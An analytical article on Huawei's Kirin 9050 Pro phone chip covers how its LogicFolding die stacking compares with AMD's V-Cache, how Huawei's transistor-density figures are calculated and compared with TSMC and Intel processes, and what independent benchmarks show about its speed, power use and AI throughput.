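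AMD's V-Cache enlarges only the L3 cache. AMD bonds a die with another 64 MB of memory to the processor die. It first put this die on top of the cores, but has put it underneath in its desktop processors since 2024. The L1 and L2 caches stay on the same die as the cores.

A core accesses the L3 only when the data it needs isn't in the L1 or L2. By then it has already waited many cycles, so going to another die adds little delay. The L3 also exchanges data with the cores through a limited number of wires, so AMD doesn't need a very fine bonding pitch. AMD sells otherwise similar processors with and without the extra die.

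### Cache under logic, or blocks on both dies

IT之家 describes the Kirin 9050 Pro as having one die for the main computing logic and another for SRAM and caches. 快科技 says all the computing logic is on one die. Downing writes that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output, and asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. On this reading, LogicFolding looks like a denser V-Cache rather than a new technique.

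Bùi also compares the concept to V-Cache but describes a much finer division, in which each major block spans both dies. In the prime core, most of the execution units, which do the calculations, are on the upper die. The L1 and L2 caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the load/store units, which read data from memory and write it back. Bùi says the graphics processor, image processor, NPU and modem are also split across both dies, and points to Kurnal's photographs as evidence.

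Both sides are therefore describing the same pictures, and they can both be right. A lower die can be mostly memory while each piece of that memory lies under the logic that uses it. "Mostly cache" describes what takes up the lower die's area but not how closely the two dies depend on each other, which is where this chip differs greatly from V-Cache.

| | AMD 3D V-Cache | Kirin 9050 Pro, according to Bùi |
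|---|---|---|
| Cache on the second die | Extra L3 | L1 and L2 of the prime core, and other blocks' caches |
| When the core needs it | After missing in L1 and L2 | For almost every read or write |
| Could the core work without it? | Yes | No |

The position of the L1 matters most. To read a value, the load/store unit sends an address to the L1, which finds the data and returns it within a few cycles of 323 picoseconds each. If the L1 is on the lower die, the signal has to cross the bond twice in that time. This path is among the most likely to limit a core's clock speed, which fits Huawei chip manager Xu Songyu's explanation that the critical paths typically run between the core's logic and its caches.

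### Testing both readings against Huawei's definition

He Tingbo defines LogicFolding as a method that "partitions digital, analog, and memory circuits across vertically stacked active tiers" to improve performance, power and area. This definition is broad enough to cover Bùi's description. It also nearly covers V-Cache, since AMD moves memory to a second tier to gain performance, so the definition can't settle the argument.

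The rest of her paper sets a higher standard, in which the gates of a single critical path are spread over both tiers. A path from the load/store unit into the L1 and back partly meets this standard, because it has working transistors on both dies. A path through the arithmetic circuits doesn't meet it if those circuits are all on the upper die.

Her admission that Huawei folded only selected critical paths seems to contradict Bùi's statement that every major block spans both dies, but both could be true if those paths are the ones between logic and memory. Each block would then extend over two dies, while most of its logic stayed flat.

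### What Huawei's numbers imply

Huawei's published figures offer further clues, starting with the prime core's footprint, which fell to 62.5% of its old value. Splitting the old core evenly between two layers would have cut it to 50%. Moving only the caches to the lower layer would give 62.5% if they had taken up 37.5% of the old core, a believable share for a core with a large L2. The estimate is rough because Huawei also redesigned the core, but it makes caches under logic more likely than an even split.

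Wire lengths support a similar conclusion. If a square block shrinks to 62.5% of its area, distances across it fall by 21%, close to the 20% that Huawei reports for typical cores. According to TrendForce's account of the September paper, some critical paths became up to 70% shorter, as expected when a cache moves from beside a unit to directly underneath it. The May paper's 30% reduction, for a core that He Tingbo doesn't identify, requires a more even split. Huawei may have folded that core more thoroughly than the prime core.

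The 5 to 7.5 million signal connections average one for every 16 to 24 µm² of the die. At the density of N+3, an area of that size holds roughly 1,800 to 2,700 transistors. That is far too few connections for Huawei to have split logic gate by gate across the whole chip, although it could have done so in small areas.

The number of connections Huawei reports is also far more than a few large caches would need. If each cache passed 1,024 bits in each direction and needed another few hundred wires for addresses and control, even 200 caches would use only about half a million connections, a tenth of the reported number.

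The easiest way to reach millions of connections without splitting any logic is to move the small memories to the other die too. A phone chip contains thousands of them, scattered through the graphics processor, NPU and other blocks, and each needs perhaps a few hundred wires. Ten thousand such memories with 300 wires each would use three million connections. So the connection count makes a simple V-Cache arrangement very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that Huawei put ordinary logic gates on both dies.

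The lower die also seems too large to do little but store data. The processor cores of the Dimensity 9500 have 23 MB of L2 and L3 cache, according to Kurnal's labels. One bit should take up about 0.057 µm² on N+2, based on the SemiAnalysis figures, so the memory cells for 23 MB would cover 11 mm². Doubling that to include the circuits that select and read the cells gives 22 mm², less than a fifth of Huawei's lower die. Other blocks' memories would add to this, but Huawei would need about 60 MB in total to fill even half of the die.

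Unless Huawei used the second die to add a great deal of memory, much of the lower die must hold something other than memory. Input/output and clock circuits take up some of it, and so must part of the main data network, which Huawei split between the tiers. The lower die should therefore contain at least some digital logic, so IT之家's caption for one of the photographs, "SRAM die", is probably too simple.

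Huawei's claim that folding memory arrays helped make them 40% faster fits the teardown less well. If every array is whole and on the lower die, the wires inside it are as long as before. Huawei may have split some arrays between the dies or put their control circuits on the upper one. The 40% figure could also come from a test circuit that differs from the product's caches.

Gates on N+2 and N+3 differ in size and speed, so designers would find it hard to distribute them freely between two dies made on different processes. If the lower die is on N+2, Huawei had a strong reason to divide the chip between logic and memory. A finer split of the logic is more plausible if both dies are on N+3.

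The evidence so far suggests that Huawei went well beyond V-Cache by putting a core's fastest caches on a different die from the circuits that use them, but most of the logic is probably still on one die. A laboratory could test this by examining the lower die directly under the prime core's execution units. Standard cells there, with wires leading up to the bonds, would show that Huawei split the logic too. Unbroken memory arrays would support the view that most of the logic is on one die.

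## How dense the chip is and how density is counted

Huawei says the chip's transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²) in one generation. TrendForce, citing the July version of He Tingbo's paper, identifies the earlier chip as the Kirin 9030 Pro. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip, debuts new Mate XT 2* (2026) reports that Huawei repeated both numbers at the chip's launch.

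Huawei also describes the increase from 155 to 238 as 55%. It is actually 53.5%, a small difference that probably comes from rounding. What Huawei counted matters more, because neither 155 nor 238 is a count of the transistors on a finished chip.

### What Huawei's formula measures

He Tingbo gives the formula in her May paper:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the cell height is the height of a row of standard cells. A slice of the row one gate pitch wide fits two transistors that share a gate, one of each type that logic circuits need. The formula divides this count of two by the area of the slice.

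The 57 nm gate pitch and 228 nm cell height that STEEL Team and colleagues measured in the Kirin 9030 Pro make it possible to check the baseline:

2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) = 153.9 MTr/mm²

That is within 1% of Huawei's 155, and an error of less than 2 nm in the cell height would explain the difference. The 153.9 figure may also explain the two percentages, since 238 is 54.6% more than 153.9.

The formula works for SMIC's older N+2 process too. Its cells are 252 nm high and its gates about 63 nm apart, which gives 126 MTr/mm². Huawei's roadmap has the same figure for its 2023 and 2024 chips, according to King of Computer Media's *Huawei's latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026). So Huawei's densities for its flat chips are consistent with each other and with outside measurements.

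These figures are theoretical maximums. The formula assumes that every gate position in every row holds two working transistors, but designers leave gaps between cells and keep some area free for wiring. The paper gives the Kirin design's area utilisation as 68%, which presumably means that standard cells fill 68% of the space available to them. Huawei didn't apply this to its figure of 155, which would have fallen to about 105. The formula also leaves out memory and analogue circuits, which take up much of a phone chip.

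### Why other companies' figures look lower

The industry more often uses a formula promoted by Mark Bohr of Intel, which Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains. It takes two common cells as typical of logic. A small NAND gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, including the gap that separates it from the next cell. A flip-flop, which stores one bit, has 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches. With a weight of 60% for the NAND gate and 40% for the flip-flop, the average is

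0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19 = 1.47 transistors per gate pitch

Huawei's formula uses 2 where the Bohr formula uses 1.47, so it gives a density 36% higher for the same silicon. The Bohr formula gives 113.4 MTr/mm² for N+3, the same figure SemiAnalysis published, and reduces Huawei's 238 to about 175. SemiAnalysis seems to have converted Huawei's later targets in the same way, since dividing 292 and 400 by 1.36 gives SemiAnalysis's figures of 215 for 2030 and, within rounding, 295 for 2031.

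Comparing densities counted by different methods is misleading. Notebookcheck compared Huawei's 238 with a density of 125 for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which would make the gain 90%. *"Folding" the Wafer*, by the blogger Jason (2026), also uses about 125 and describes it as an estimate for the whole chip, including its memory and analogue circuits. Huawei's 238 is a theoretical figure, so it should be compared with 155.

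### How the second die gets from 155 to 238

Huawei's formula has no term for a second tier. The obvious extension is to add the densities of the two dies. Two N+3 dies would then give 310 MTr/mm². If the lower die is on N+2, as the usual reading of the die photographs suggests, the sum is 155 + 126 = 281 MTr/mm². Huawei's figure of 238 is well below both, so the company must have taken another step that the May paper doesn't explain.

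If the upper die contributes the full 155, the lower one adds only 83, about two thirds of the density of N+2 and just over half that of N+3. What follows is inference, because Huawei hasn't published the calculation in that paper.

Huawei may have counted only the part of the lower die that holds standard cells. On N+2, cells would have to cover 66% of that die to add 83, which is hard to reconcile with reports that the die is mostly cache. Jason makes a similar calculation for two N+3 dies. He assumes that a fully folded chip would gain about 80% after losses to vertical wiring, and concludes that Huawei folded about 70% of the area. But the 80% is a guess, and he wrote in May, before anyone outside Huawei could open the chip.

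A more likely explanation is that Huawei compared finished layouts. The prime core's circuit now fits in 62.5% of its old footprint, which makes it 1.6 times as dense. If the footprint of a larger sample of circuits fell to 65%, density would rise from the baseline of 155 to 238. Angstronomics reports that TSMC used this method for its 5 nm process, basing its density claims on layouts of an Arm processor core rather than on gate pitch and cell height. If Huawei did the same, the formula in its paper explains the 155 but not the increase.

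Because there are so many ways to arrive at 83, we can't use the number to tell which process SMIC used for the lower die. The number doesn't match a full tier of either process.

### Density per square millimetre of silicon

The 238 MTr/mm² figure is the density per unit of footprint. The two dies have equal areas, so each square millimetre of footprint contains two square millimetres of silicon, with an average density of 119 MTr/mm². This is 23% lower than in the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro and slightly lower than Huawei's figure for the N+2 chips of 2023.

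The die sizes show what Huawei gained and what it used to get there. Multiplying each density by the chip's footprint gives its theoretical capacity for transistors:

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 120.65 mm² | −14% |
| Total silicon | about 140 mm² | 241 mm² | +72% |
| Density per footprint | 155 | 238 | +54% |
| Density per silicon | 155 | 119 | −23% |
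| Theoretical capacity | 21.7 billion | 28.7 billion | +32% |

The new chip has room for about a third more transistors, rather than half more, because its footprint is smaller. A flat N+3 chip with the same capacity would measure about 185 mm². Stacking reduced the footprint by 35% compared with that chip, but used 30% more silicon.

Huawei can make this jump only once with two tiers. He Tingbo says the same increase used to take three years of shrinking transistors. Huawei's density rose from 126 to 155 MTr/mm² between 2023 and 2025, and at that pace a 53.5% increase would take about four years. But King of Computer Media lists targets of 252, 266, 277 and 292 MTr/mm² for 2027 to 2030, increases of only 4 to 6% a year. Density jumps again only in 2031, when Huawei may add a third tier.

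### The objection to counting by footprint

STEEL Team and colleagues object that Huawei's figure isn't comparable with the densities of other manufacturers' processes, because adding a layer raises it without finer manufacturing. In its summary of Huawei's May announcement, Caixin also reported that industry insiders cautioned against comparing the figures directly with conventional progress between nodes.

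SemiAnalysis's counterexample is AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a die made on TSMC's 2 nm process on one made on a 3 nm process and has a theoretical density of 460.2 MTr/mm² of footprint. That figure appears to use the Bohr formula, since SemiAnalysis compares it with 295, its converted figure for Huawei's 2031 chip. The comparable figure for the Kirin 9050 Pro is therefore 175, not 238, which makes the AMD chip 2.6 times as dense.

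That ratio is probably a little unfair to Huawei. The 460.2 is close to the figure for both AMD dies filled with the densest logic their processes allow. The same calculation for the Kirin, with N+3 above N+2, gives about 206, which reduces AMD's lead to 2.2 times. Neither chip is full of dense logic, but the example is still valid because companies with better processes can stack dies too. King of Computer Media reports that analysts make the same argument and expect stacking to widen the leaders' advantage if they apply it to their EUV processes.

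Huawei's best defence is that footprint matters in a phone. TechSoda suggests that a smaller core could free space for a bigger battery, but the whole die shrank by only about 19 mm², the area of a square less than 4.5 mm on a side. The Kirin 9030 Pro also has the phone's memory stacked on top of the processor in the same package. If Huawei kept that arrangement, a smaller die may not make the package smaller.

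Wire length is a stronger argument for counting density per footprint. A density 1.535 times as high implies distances about 19% shorter, close to the 20% cut in wire length that TrendForce reports for typical cores. Density per footprint is therefore a good guide to how close together the circuits are, which affects both speed and power. The figure of 119 MTr/mm² of silicon is a better guide to cost, because SMIC has to process both wafers.

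### Is the chip equivalent to 3 nm?

In August, before the launch, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Readies Mate 90, XT2 for Sept. with Tau Scaling Chips* (2026) repeated a report from the Chinese technology site MyDrivers that the chip's "overall process performance" was comparable to the 3 nm level. MyDrivers cited unnamed sources. He Tingbo's May paper doesn't compare the chip with 3 nm processes.

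The density figures that seem to support the claim were calculated with different formulas. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives 215.6 MTr/mm² for the densest cells of N3E, TSMC's second and more widely used 3 nm process. Huawei's figure of 238 MTr/mm² is 10% higher. The table below applies both formulas to every process, using published gate pitches and cell heights. The results for N3E differ from WikiChip Fuse's by less than 1%.

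| Process or chip | Gate pitch × cell height | Huawei's formula | Bohr formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9050 Pro, per silicon | | 119 | 88 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 nm | 126 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 nm | 146 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 nm | 154 | 113 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 nm | 187 | 138 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, per footprint | | 238 | 175 |
| TSMC N3E, taller and faster cells | 48 × 169 nm | 247 | 182 |
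| TSMC N3E, densest cells | 48 × 143 nm | 291 | 215 |

By the same formula, the Kirin is 18% less dense than N3E's densest cells, even when counted by footprint. It comes within 4% of N3E's taller cells, which designers use where speed matters more than area. The densest cells are the better comparison for SMIC's cells because both have two fins per transistor.

TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3B, is slightly denser than N3E. Its gates can be as little as 45 nm apart, and *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that TSMC gave up a little logic density when it moved from N3B to N3E. The Kirin is therefore at least 18% less dense than N3B as well.

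Huawei's chip compares better with Intel's 18A process. Caixin described 238 MTr/mm² as matching 18A. SemiAnalysis puts N+3's density 38% below that of the high-density version of 18A, which implies about 183 MTr/mm² for Intel by the Bohr formula. The Kirin's 175 MTr/mm² is only 4% lower, though Huawei needs two layers of transistors to reach it and Intel uses one.

The Kirin 9050 Pro's density per footprint is between those of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes, but its density per silicon area is below that of N6, a 7 nm-class process. Calling the chip "3 nm equivalent" is therefore an exaggeration by the first measure and wrong by the second. ActuIA's *Huawei Announces LogicFolding* describes Huawei's 1.4 nm target for 2031 as "an effect of counting by ground projection", and the same is true of the "3 nm equivalent" label.

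Density is also a poor measure of "process performance", the phrase in TrendForce's report. A new process usually makes transistors better as well as smaller. According to Patel and Ahmad, TSMC initially promised that its 3 nm process would use about 27% less power than its 5 nm process at the same performance. Stacking doesn't improve the transistors, which remain those of a 7 nm-class process.

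### What a transistor count would add

A total transistor count would test Huawei's figure more directly than any formula, as it did for TSMC's N5. According to Angstronomics, people assumed for years that N5 had about 171 MTr/mm², because TSMC had claimed a 1.8-fold improvement over its previous process. Then Apple announced that its A14, the first N5 chip, had 11.8 billion transistors. On a die of about 88 mm², that is 134 MTr/mm². Measurements of the cells later gave 137.6 MTr/mm².

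The May paper gives no transistor count for the Kirin, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying 238 MTr/mm² by the 68% utilisation gives 162 MTr/mm², or 19.5 billion transistors for the whole chip. A second estimate uses Angstronomics' finding that the average density of phone chips has usually been close to the Bohr figure for their process. If that holds for a stacked chip, the Kirin's Bohr figure of 175 MTr/mm² would mean about 21 billion transistors.

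Apple's 2023 A17 Pro, made on N3B, has 19 billion transistors on 103 mm², or 184 MTr/mm², according to FlameTail and Doug S in the AnandTech forum discussion *Leading Edge Foundry Node advances (TSMC, Samsung Foundry, Intel)*. If the estimates are right, the Kirin has about as many transistors as Apple's chip or slightly more, with a footprint 17% larger and 2.3 times as much silicon. The gap with 3 nm looks smaller in this comparison than in cell dimensions because memory hardly shrank in TSMC's 3 nm processes, which limited the A17 Pro's average density.

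Memory could also push the Kirin's real transistor count above these estimates. SemiAnalysis measured the area of the large shared cache in two earlier Kirins. At the usual six transistors per bit, its measurements imply densities of about 160 MTr/mm² on N+3 and 132 on N+2, including the circuits around the cells. A lower die filled mostly with cache could therefore be much denser than the 83 MTr/mm² it adds to Huawei's figure. If the two dies instead averaged the Bohr densities of N+3 and N+2, the chip would have about 25 billion transistors.

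A transistor count near 20 billion would suggest that Huawei's figure of 238, with its stated utilisation, describes the whole chip fairly well. A count near 25 billion would mean that Huawei left much of the lower die's memory out of that figure. Separate counts for the two dies would be even more useful, because they would show how much of the increase came from logic and how much from cache.

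## How the phones performed in independent tests

By 14 September 2026, almost as soon as the Mate XT 2 went on sale, the channel Geekerwan had published independent test results for processor performance, gaming, AI and power. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reports the main numbers, which still seem to be the most detailed independent measurements of the Kirin 9050 Pro's performance.

### What each kind of test measures

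Geekbench times a phone on short jobs, such as compressing files and editing photos, and turns the times into scores. Twice the score means twice the speed. The single-core score comes from one core, normally the fastest, and is a good guide to how quickly an app opens or a web page responds. The multi-core score comes from all the cores and matters more for jobs that can easily be split between cores, such as exporting a video. The jobs are short, so the phone has little time to heat up.

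Graphics benchmarks such as 3DMark draw the same scenes on every phone and count the frames per second. Games usually cap the frame rate, often at 60, so two phones that reach the cap look equally fast even if one could go much faster. Testers therefore also record how much power each phone draws during a game.

Testers make a power curve by running the same job at several speeds and plotting performance against power. A peak score corresponds to the top end of the curve, where chips are least efficient. The rest of the curve shows how much energy the phone uses at the moderate speeds it runs at most of the time.

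### Geekerwan's processor scores

Geekerwan ran Geekbench 7 on the Mate XT 2 and compared its peak scores with those of five other chips. The last two columns show how much faster or slower each chip is than the Kirin 9050 Pro.

| Chip | Year | Single-core | Multi-core | Single-core difference | Multi-core difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3421 | 10099 | +89% | +24% |
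| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2520 | 8571 | +39% | +5% |
| **Kirin 9050 Pro** | 2026 | 1813 | 8159 | | |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2725 | 7784 | +50% | −5% |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1987 | 7126 | +10% | −13% |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1596 | 6802 | −12% | −17% |

The new chip is 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on a single core and 20% faster on all cores. In multi-core work, it is ahead of both 2023 chips and close to the Dimensity 9400, but on a single core it beats only its predecessor.

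快科技 also places the chip in the same tier as Apple's 2024 A18 Pro. Geekerwan had no Geekbench 7 result for the A18 Pro, so that ranking is an estimate. It can only apply to multi-core speed, because even the older A17 Pro is 50% faster on one core.

The 20% multi-core gain that Geekerwan measured is close to Huawei's claim of just over 23% against the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei's larger launch figures, 24% more single-core and 52% more multi-core performance, were relative to the older Kirin 9020. *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？* (前HR随笔, 2026) repeats those figures without naming the older chip.

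### How much of the gain comes from clock speed

The prime core's maximum clock rose by 12.7%, to 3.1 GHz. Dividing the single-core gain by this clock gain leaves almost nothing:

1.136 / 1.127 = 1.008

If both cores ran at their maximum speed, the new one did less than 1% more work per clock cycle, so the faster clock can account for nearly all of the single-core gain. This is consistent with 快科技's remark that Huawei didn't change the core's internal design much.

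Geekerwan's result doesn't agree with Huawei's own power test, which implied that the new core does about 10% more work per cycle. With that gain and a 12.7% higher clock speed, the core should have scored about 1,980 (1596 × 1.127 × 1.10), but Geekerwan measured 1813. One possible explanation is that the core never reached 3.1 GHz during the test. A core that does 10% more work per cycle would have scored 1813 at about 2.84 GHz.

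The multi-core gain also has other causes. According to Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro*, the older chip had one prime core, four middle cores at up to 2.27 GHz and four small cores at up to 1.72 GHz. The new chip has one prime core, two cores at 2.7 GHz, four at 2.2 GHz and two small ones. In effect, Huawei replaced two small cores with two much faster ones that can each run two threads. That change would raise the multi-core score even without LogicFolding.

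A 20% gain is small for that change. The combined clock speed of the prime and middle cores rose 46%, from 11.8 GHz in the old chip to 17.3 GHz in the new one. Cores compete for memory and a limited power budget, so the score should rise by less than 46%, but such a large shortfall makes it more likely that something held the cores back.

### Did the test conditions hold the chip back?

快科技 treats the scores as provisional for three reasons. The makers of Geekbench 7 had not yet adapted it to HarmonyOS. The system's rules locked the prime and middle cores below their full speed while the benchmark ran. The tri-fold Mate XT 2 also can't shed heat well enough for the chip to run at its limit. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher than the scores.

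That would put the single-core score at about 1,990 to 2,090 and the multi-core score at about 8,970 to 9,380. The prime core would match or slightly beat the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, but the A17 Pro would still be more than 30% faster on one core. In multi-core work, the Kirin would overtake the Dimensity 9400 and come within about 7 to 11% of the A19 Pro.

快科技 doesn't explain how it arrived at 10 to 15%. The same correction may apply to the Kirin 9030 Pro, since Huawei's older phones run HarmonyOS too. If HarmonyOS slowed both chips by the same percentage, the gains of 14% and 20% would hold, and only the comparisons with Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek would change.

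Cooling is probably the least important of the three reasons for the single-core score, because one core running for a few seconds doesn't heat a phone much. Cooling matters more when all nine cores are busy, and most in long games.

In the same article, 快科技 also cites losses of 5 to 7% in single-core performance, 15 to 35% in multi-core performance and 10 to 15% in games and graphics. These figures are hard to interpret and are based on data from 卓易通 (Zhuoyitong), which 快科技 describes as monitoring software. Zhuoyitong is an app that lets HarmonyOS phones run Android apps, so the percentages are more likely to be the speed that Android apps lose when they run through it. If so, an Android version of Geekbench could give a multi-core score a third too low on a Huawei phone.

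### Power at the same frequency

The Kirin 9050 Pro did better in Geekerwan's power tests than in the speed tests. At the same clock frequency, its processor cores used over 30% less power than those of the Kirin 9030 Pro.

With the frequency held constant, the saving has to come mainly from lower capacitance and lower voltage. Huawei's figures for the prime core suggested about 12% less energy for the same work at a given voltage. If capacitance fell by that much, a voltage about 11% lower would be enough to bring the total saving to 30%:

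0.88 × 0.89² ≈ 0.70

Bùi expects LogicFolding's shorter connections to allow a lower voltage at the same clock speed. The test is one of the cleaner comparisons available, because SMIC's process didn't advance by a generation and the core design changed little. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of folding. For example, SMIC may have improved N+3 during the year, and Huawei's adjustment of clock timing after manufacture could also save some voltage.

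Huawei's 41% saving comes from a different test, in which the two prime cores did the same amount of work and the new one ran at a 9% lower clock speed. The slower clock alone would increase Geekerwan's 30% saving to 36% (0.70 × 0.91 = 0.64). A slower core also needs less voltage, and reducing the voltage by about 4% would bring the saving to 41%. The two results are therefore compatible if the new core does 10% more work per cycle.

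A literal reading of the Geekbench scores suggests that the new core does no more work per clock cycle than the old one. If so, comparing the two at equal frequency would be the same as comparing them at equal performance, and Huawei's 41% saving would look optimistic. But Huawei reported a saving of only 23% with Geekbench 6 as the workload, and Geekerwan's result lies between Huawei's two figures.

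The Kirin's multi-core power curve almost exactly matches that of the Dimensity 9400, which is remarkable for a 7 nm-class chip because TSMC makes the Dimensity on a 3 nm process. 快科技 places the Dimensity 9400 in the current top tier for efficiency, which is generous to a 2024 chip that MediaTek has since replaced. The Kirin also has an advantage in multi-core tests because it can share the work among its many cores and run each one slowly.

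The prime core on its own is much less efficient. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Kirin 9030 Pro's prime core used about 5.4 times as much energy as one of Apple's small, battery-saving cores for the same integer work. A 30% saving would reduce that to about 3.8 times, a big improvement in one year but still a wide gap.

### Games, graphics and AI

Geekerwan found that the Mate XT 2 ran games at about the same frame rates as phones with the Snapdragon 8 Elite, Qualcomm's flagship chip of 2024, while using considerably less power. This may be the most useful result for phone owners, because games run much longer than benchmarks and power use affects heat and battery life.

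快科技's account doesn't name the games or give the power in watts. It describes the performance as full frame rate, which suggests that both chips were reaching the games' frame caps. If so, the Kirin is fast enough for those games and needs less power to run them, but the test doesn't show that the two graphics processors are equally fast. The phones may also have rendered the games at different resolutions, which would affect power use.

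The chip would probably compare less well in uncapped graphics tests. The American investment research firm Bernstein puts its graphics gain over the Kirin 9030 Pro at 39%, close to the 40% Huawei claimed, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Even with that gain, the leading Qualcomm and MediaTek chips of 2025 would still be 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast in 3DMark, based on SemiAnalysis's comparison of those chips with the Kirin 9030 Pro.

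The Geekbench database lists the new graphics processor as a six-core Maleoon 955 running at 1.05 GHz, according to ePrice's *中國產晶片實力解密 華為 Mate 90 Pro Max 跑分曝光， Kirin 9050 Pro 九核心規格揭曉*. The Kirin 9030 Pro also had six graphics cores, so Huawei presumably doubled the compute units in each core rather than the number of cores.

Of Huawei's claims, the one about AI performance is closest to an outside measurement. Geekerwan measured 67.7 TOPS with 8-bit integers, 97% of Huawei's stated maximum of 70 TOPS. The measured result is 133% higher than the old chip's 29 TOPS, and the theoretical maximum is 141% higher. 快科技 rounds the gain up to "about 150%".

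TOPS measures arithmetic speed, but a phone running a large language model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The 30-billion-parameter model that Huawei advertises has about two billion active parameters. If each is stored in four bits, the phone has to read about 1 GB for every word or piece of a word it writes. Memory speed could therefore limit how fast the model runs long before the NPU reaches 67.7 TOPS.

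### Lower scores from the Mate 90 Pro Max

The Mate 90 Pro Max's first public scores were lower than the tri-fold's, although a conventional phone should cool the same chip better. ePrice, citing the phone site GSMArena, reported on 8 October that entries for the Pro Max in the Geekbench 7 database averaged 1317 in single-core and 5381 in multi-core. The best entries reached 1528 and 6169.

| Phone and chip | Single-core | Multi-core |
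|---|---|---|
| Mate XT 2, Kirin 9050 Pro (Geekerwan) | 1813 | 8159 |
| Mate 90 Pro Max, best entries | 1528 | 6169 |
| Mate 90 Pro Max, average | 1317 | 5381 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro (Geekerwan) | 1596 | 6802 |

Reporters interpreted the same entries very differently. Amprazis (2026), in *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max*, saw a huge increase in performance and placed the phone close to a chip he calls the "Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 3", probably meaning the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. ePrice placed it between the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 of 2021 and its successor, the 8 Gen 2. DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max’in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı* called the performance a disappointment and put the chip several generations behind its rivals. For these scores, ePrice's comparison is more accurate than Amprazis's, since even the best single-core entry is 23% below Geekerwan's result for the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3.

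But the scores are suspect. The 9050 Pro's best entries are 4% lower on one core and 9% lower on all cores than Geekerwan's scores for the Kirin 9030 Pro. A chip with a 13% faster clock and more fast cores, in a phone with ordinary cooling, shouldn't be slower than its predecessor, so the tests must have been run under different conditions.

Scores in the Geekbench database may be lower than Geekerwan's because anyone can upload a result, and a phone may have been warm, in a power-saving mode or busy with other apps. The Android layer could also have lowered them. Multi-core losses of 15 to 35% would reduce Geekerwan's 8,159 to between about 5,300 and 6,940, a range that includes both the database average and the best entry. The layer explains the single-core scores less well, because the best one is 16% below Geekerwan's and the reported single-core loss is only 5 to 7%. The average could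 also include some phones with the standard Kirin 9050.

Something similar happened a year earlier. In November 2025, Wccftech's *Kirin 9030’s 9-Core CPU Cluster Spotted In Latest Benchmark Leak* (2025) described early Geekbench 6 entries for the Kirin 9030 as "comically slow", with competing chips up to 346% faster (almost 4.5 times as fast). In Geekerwan's later test, the A19 Pro was 2.1 times as fast as the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 1.5 times as fast on all cores. The plain Kirin 9030 is somewhat weaker than the Pro, but not by enough to explain the difference between the early entries and the later test.

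Geekerwan's scores are therefore the better guide to what the chip can do. The Mate 90 Pro Max entries could still reflect the performance owners get, if their apps run through the same Android layer or under the same speed limits.

### Heat and speed under sustained load

As of early December 2026, no independent tester appears to have published a temperature or sustained-load test of the Mate XT 2 or the Mate 90 Pro Max. This is the biggest gap in the independent evidence, because heat was the main objection to stacking logic.

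3DMark's stress test repeats a one-minute scene 20 times and compares the slowest run with the fastest. If the last runs are much slower, the phone has reduced its clock speed to stay cool. Testers usually measure the temperature of the case at the same time, since a phone can also keep up its speed by running uncomfortably hot.

The most revealing version of this test for the Kirin 9050 Pro would run the prime core at full speed for many minutes, because Huawei's figures suggest that this core produces about 75% more heat per square millimetre at its maximum than the old one did. Comparing the two phones would separate the effect of the tri-fold's cooling from that of the stacked chip.

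Geekerwan's game tests are the nearest substitute. A phone that uses less power over a whole game has less heat to remove, so one that plays at the frame cap with power to spare probably isn't overheating. The tests are weak evidence of how the phone handles heavier work without a cap, such as exporting a long video.

Reviewers and analysts offer only general judgements. 爱范儿, which tried the Collector's Edition, called the Kirin 9050 Pro models Huawei's best-performing conventional phones in recent years. Bernstein thinks the chip controls heat better than its predecessor, according to 快科技, but also lists heat and manufacturing yield as problems that stacked chips still have to overcome in mass production.

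### Bernstein's estimate of the gap to Apple

Bernstein estimated in September 2026 that Huawei's phone chips were about three years behind Apple's, down from about four years with the previous generation. It called the Kirin 9050 Pro an "underappreciated breakthrough" and credited the improvement to architecture rather than smaller transistors.

The estimate seems to be based largely on the Kirin 9050 Pro beating the A17 Pro, which Apple had released three years earlier, in September 2023, in Geekbench's multi-core test. Both 快科技 and Jin report that Bernstein used Geekbench 6. But Geekerwan found the same lead over the A17 Pro and the same 20% gain over the Kirin 9030 Pro in Geekbench 7, so Bernstein may have used those scores, and one outlet may have copied the wrong version number from another. Jin's source was a fan site, Huawei Central, not Bernstein's report. If Bernstein did run or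 collect Geekbench 6 scores, the agreement between the two versions would make the multi-core result somewhat more reliable.

Geekerwan's scores allow a rough check of the estimate. From the A17 Pro to the A19 Pro two years later, Apple's single-core scores rose by about 12% a year and its multi-core scores by about 14% a year. If Apple improved at the same pace before 2023, these rates give the date when an Apple chip would have matched each Kirin's score, and how long that was before the Kirin's release.

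| Estimated lag behind Apple | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-core | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Single-core | 6.9 years | 6.6 years |

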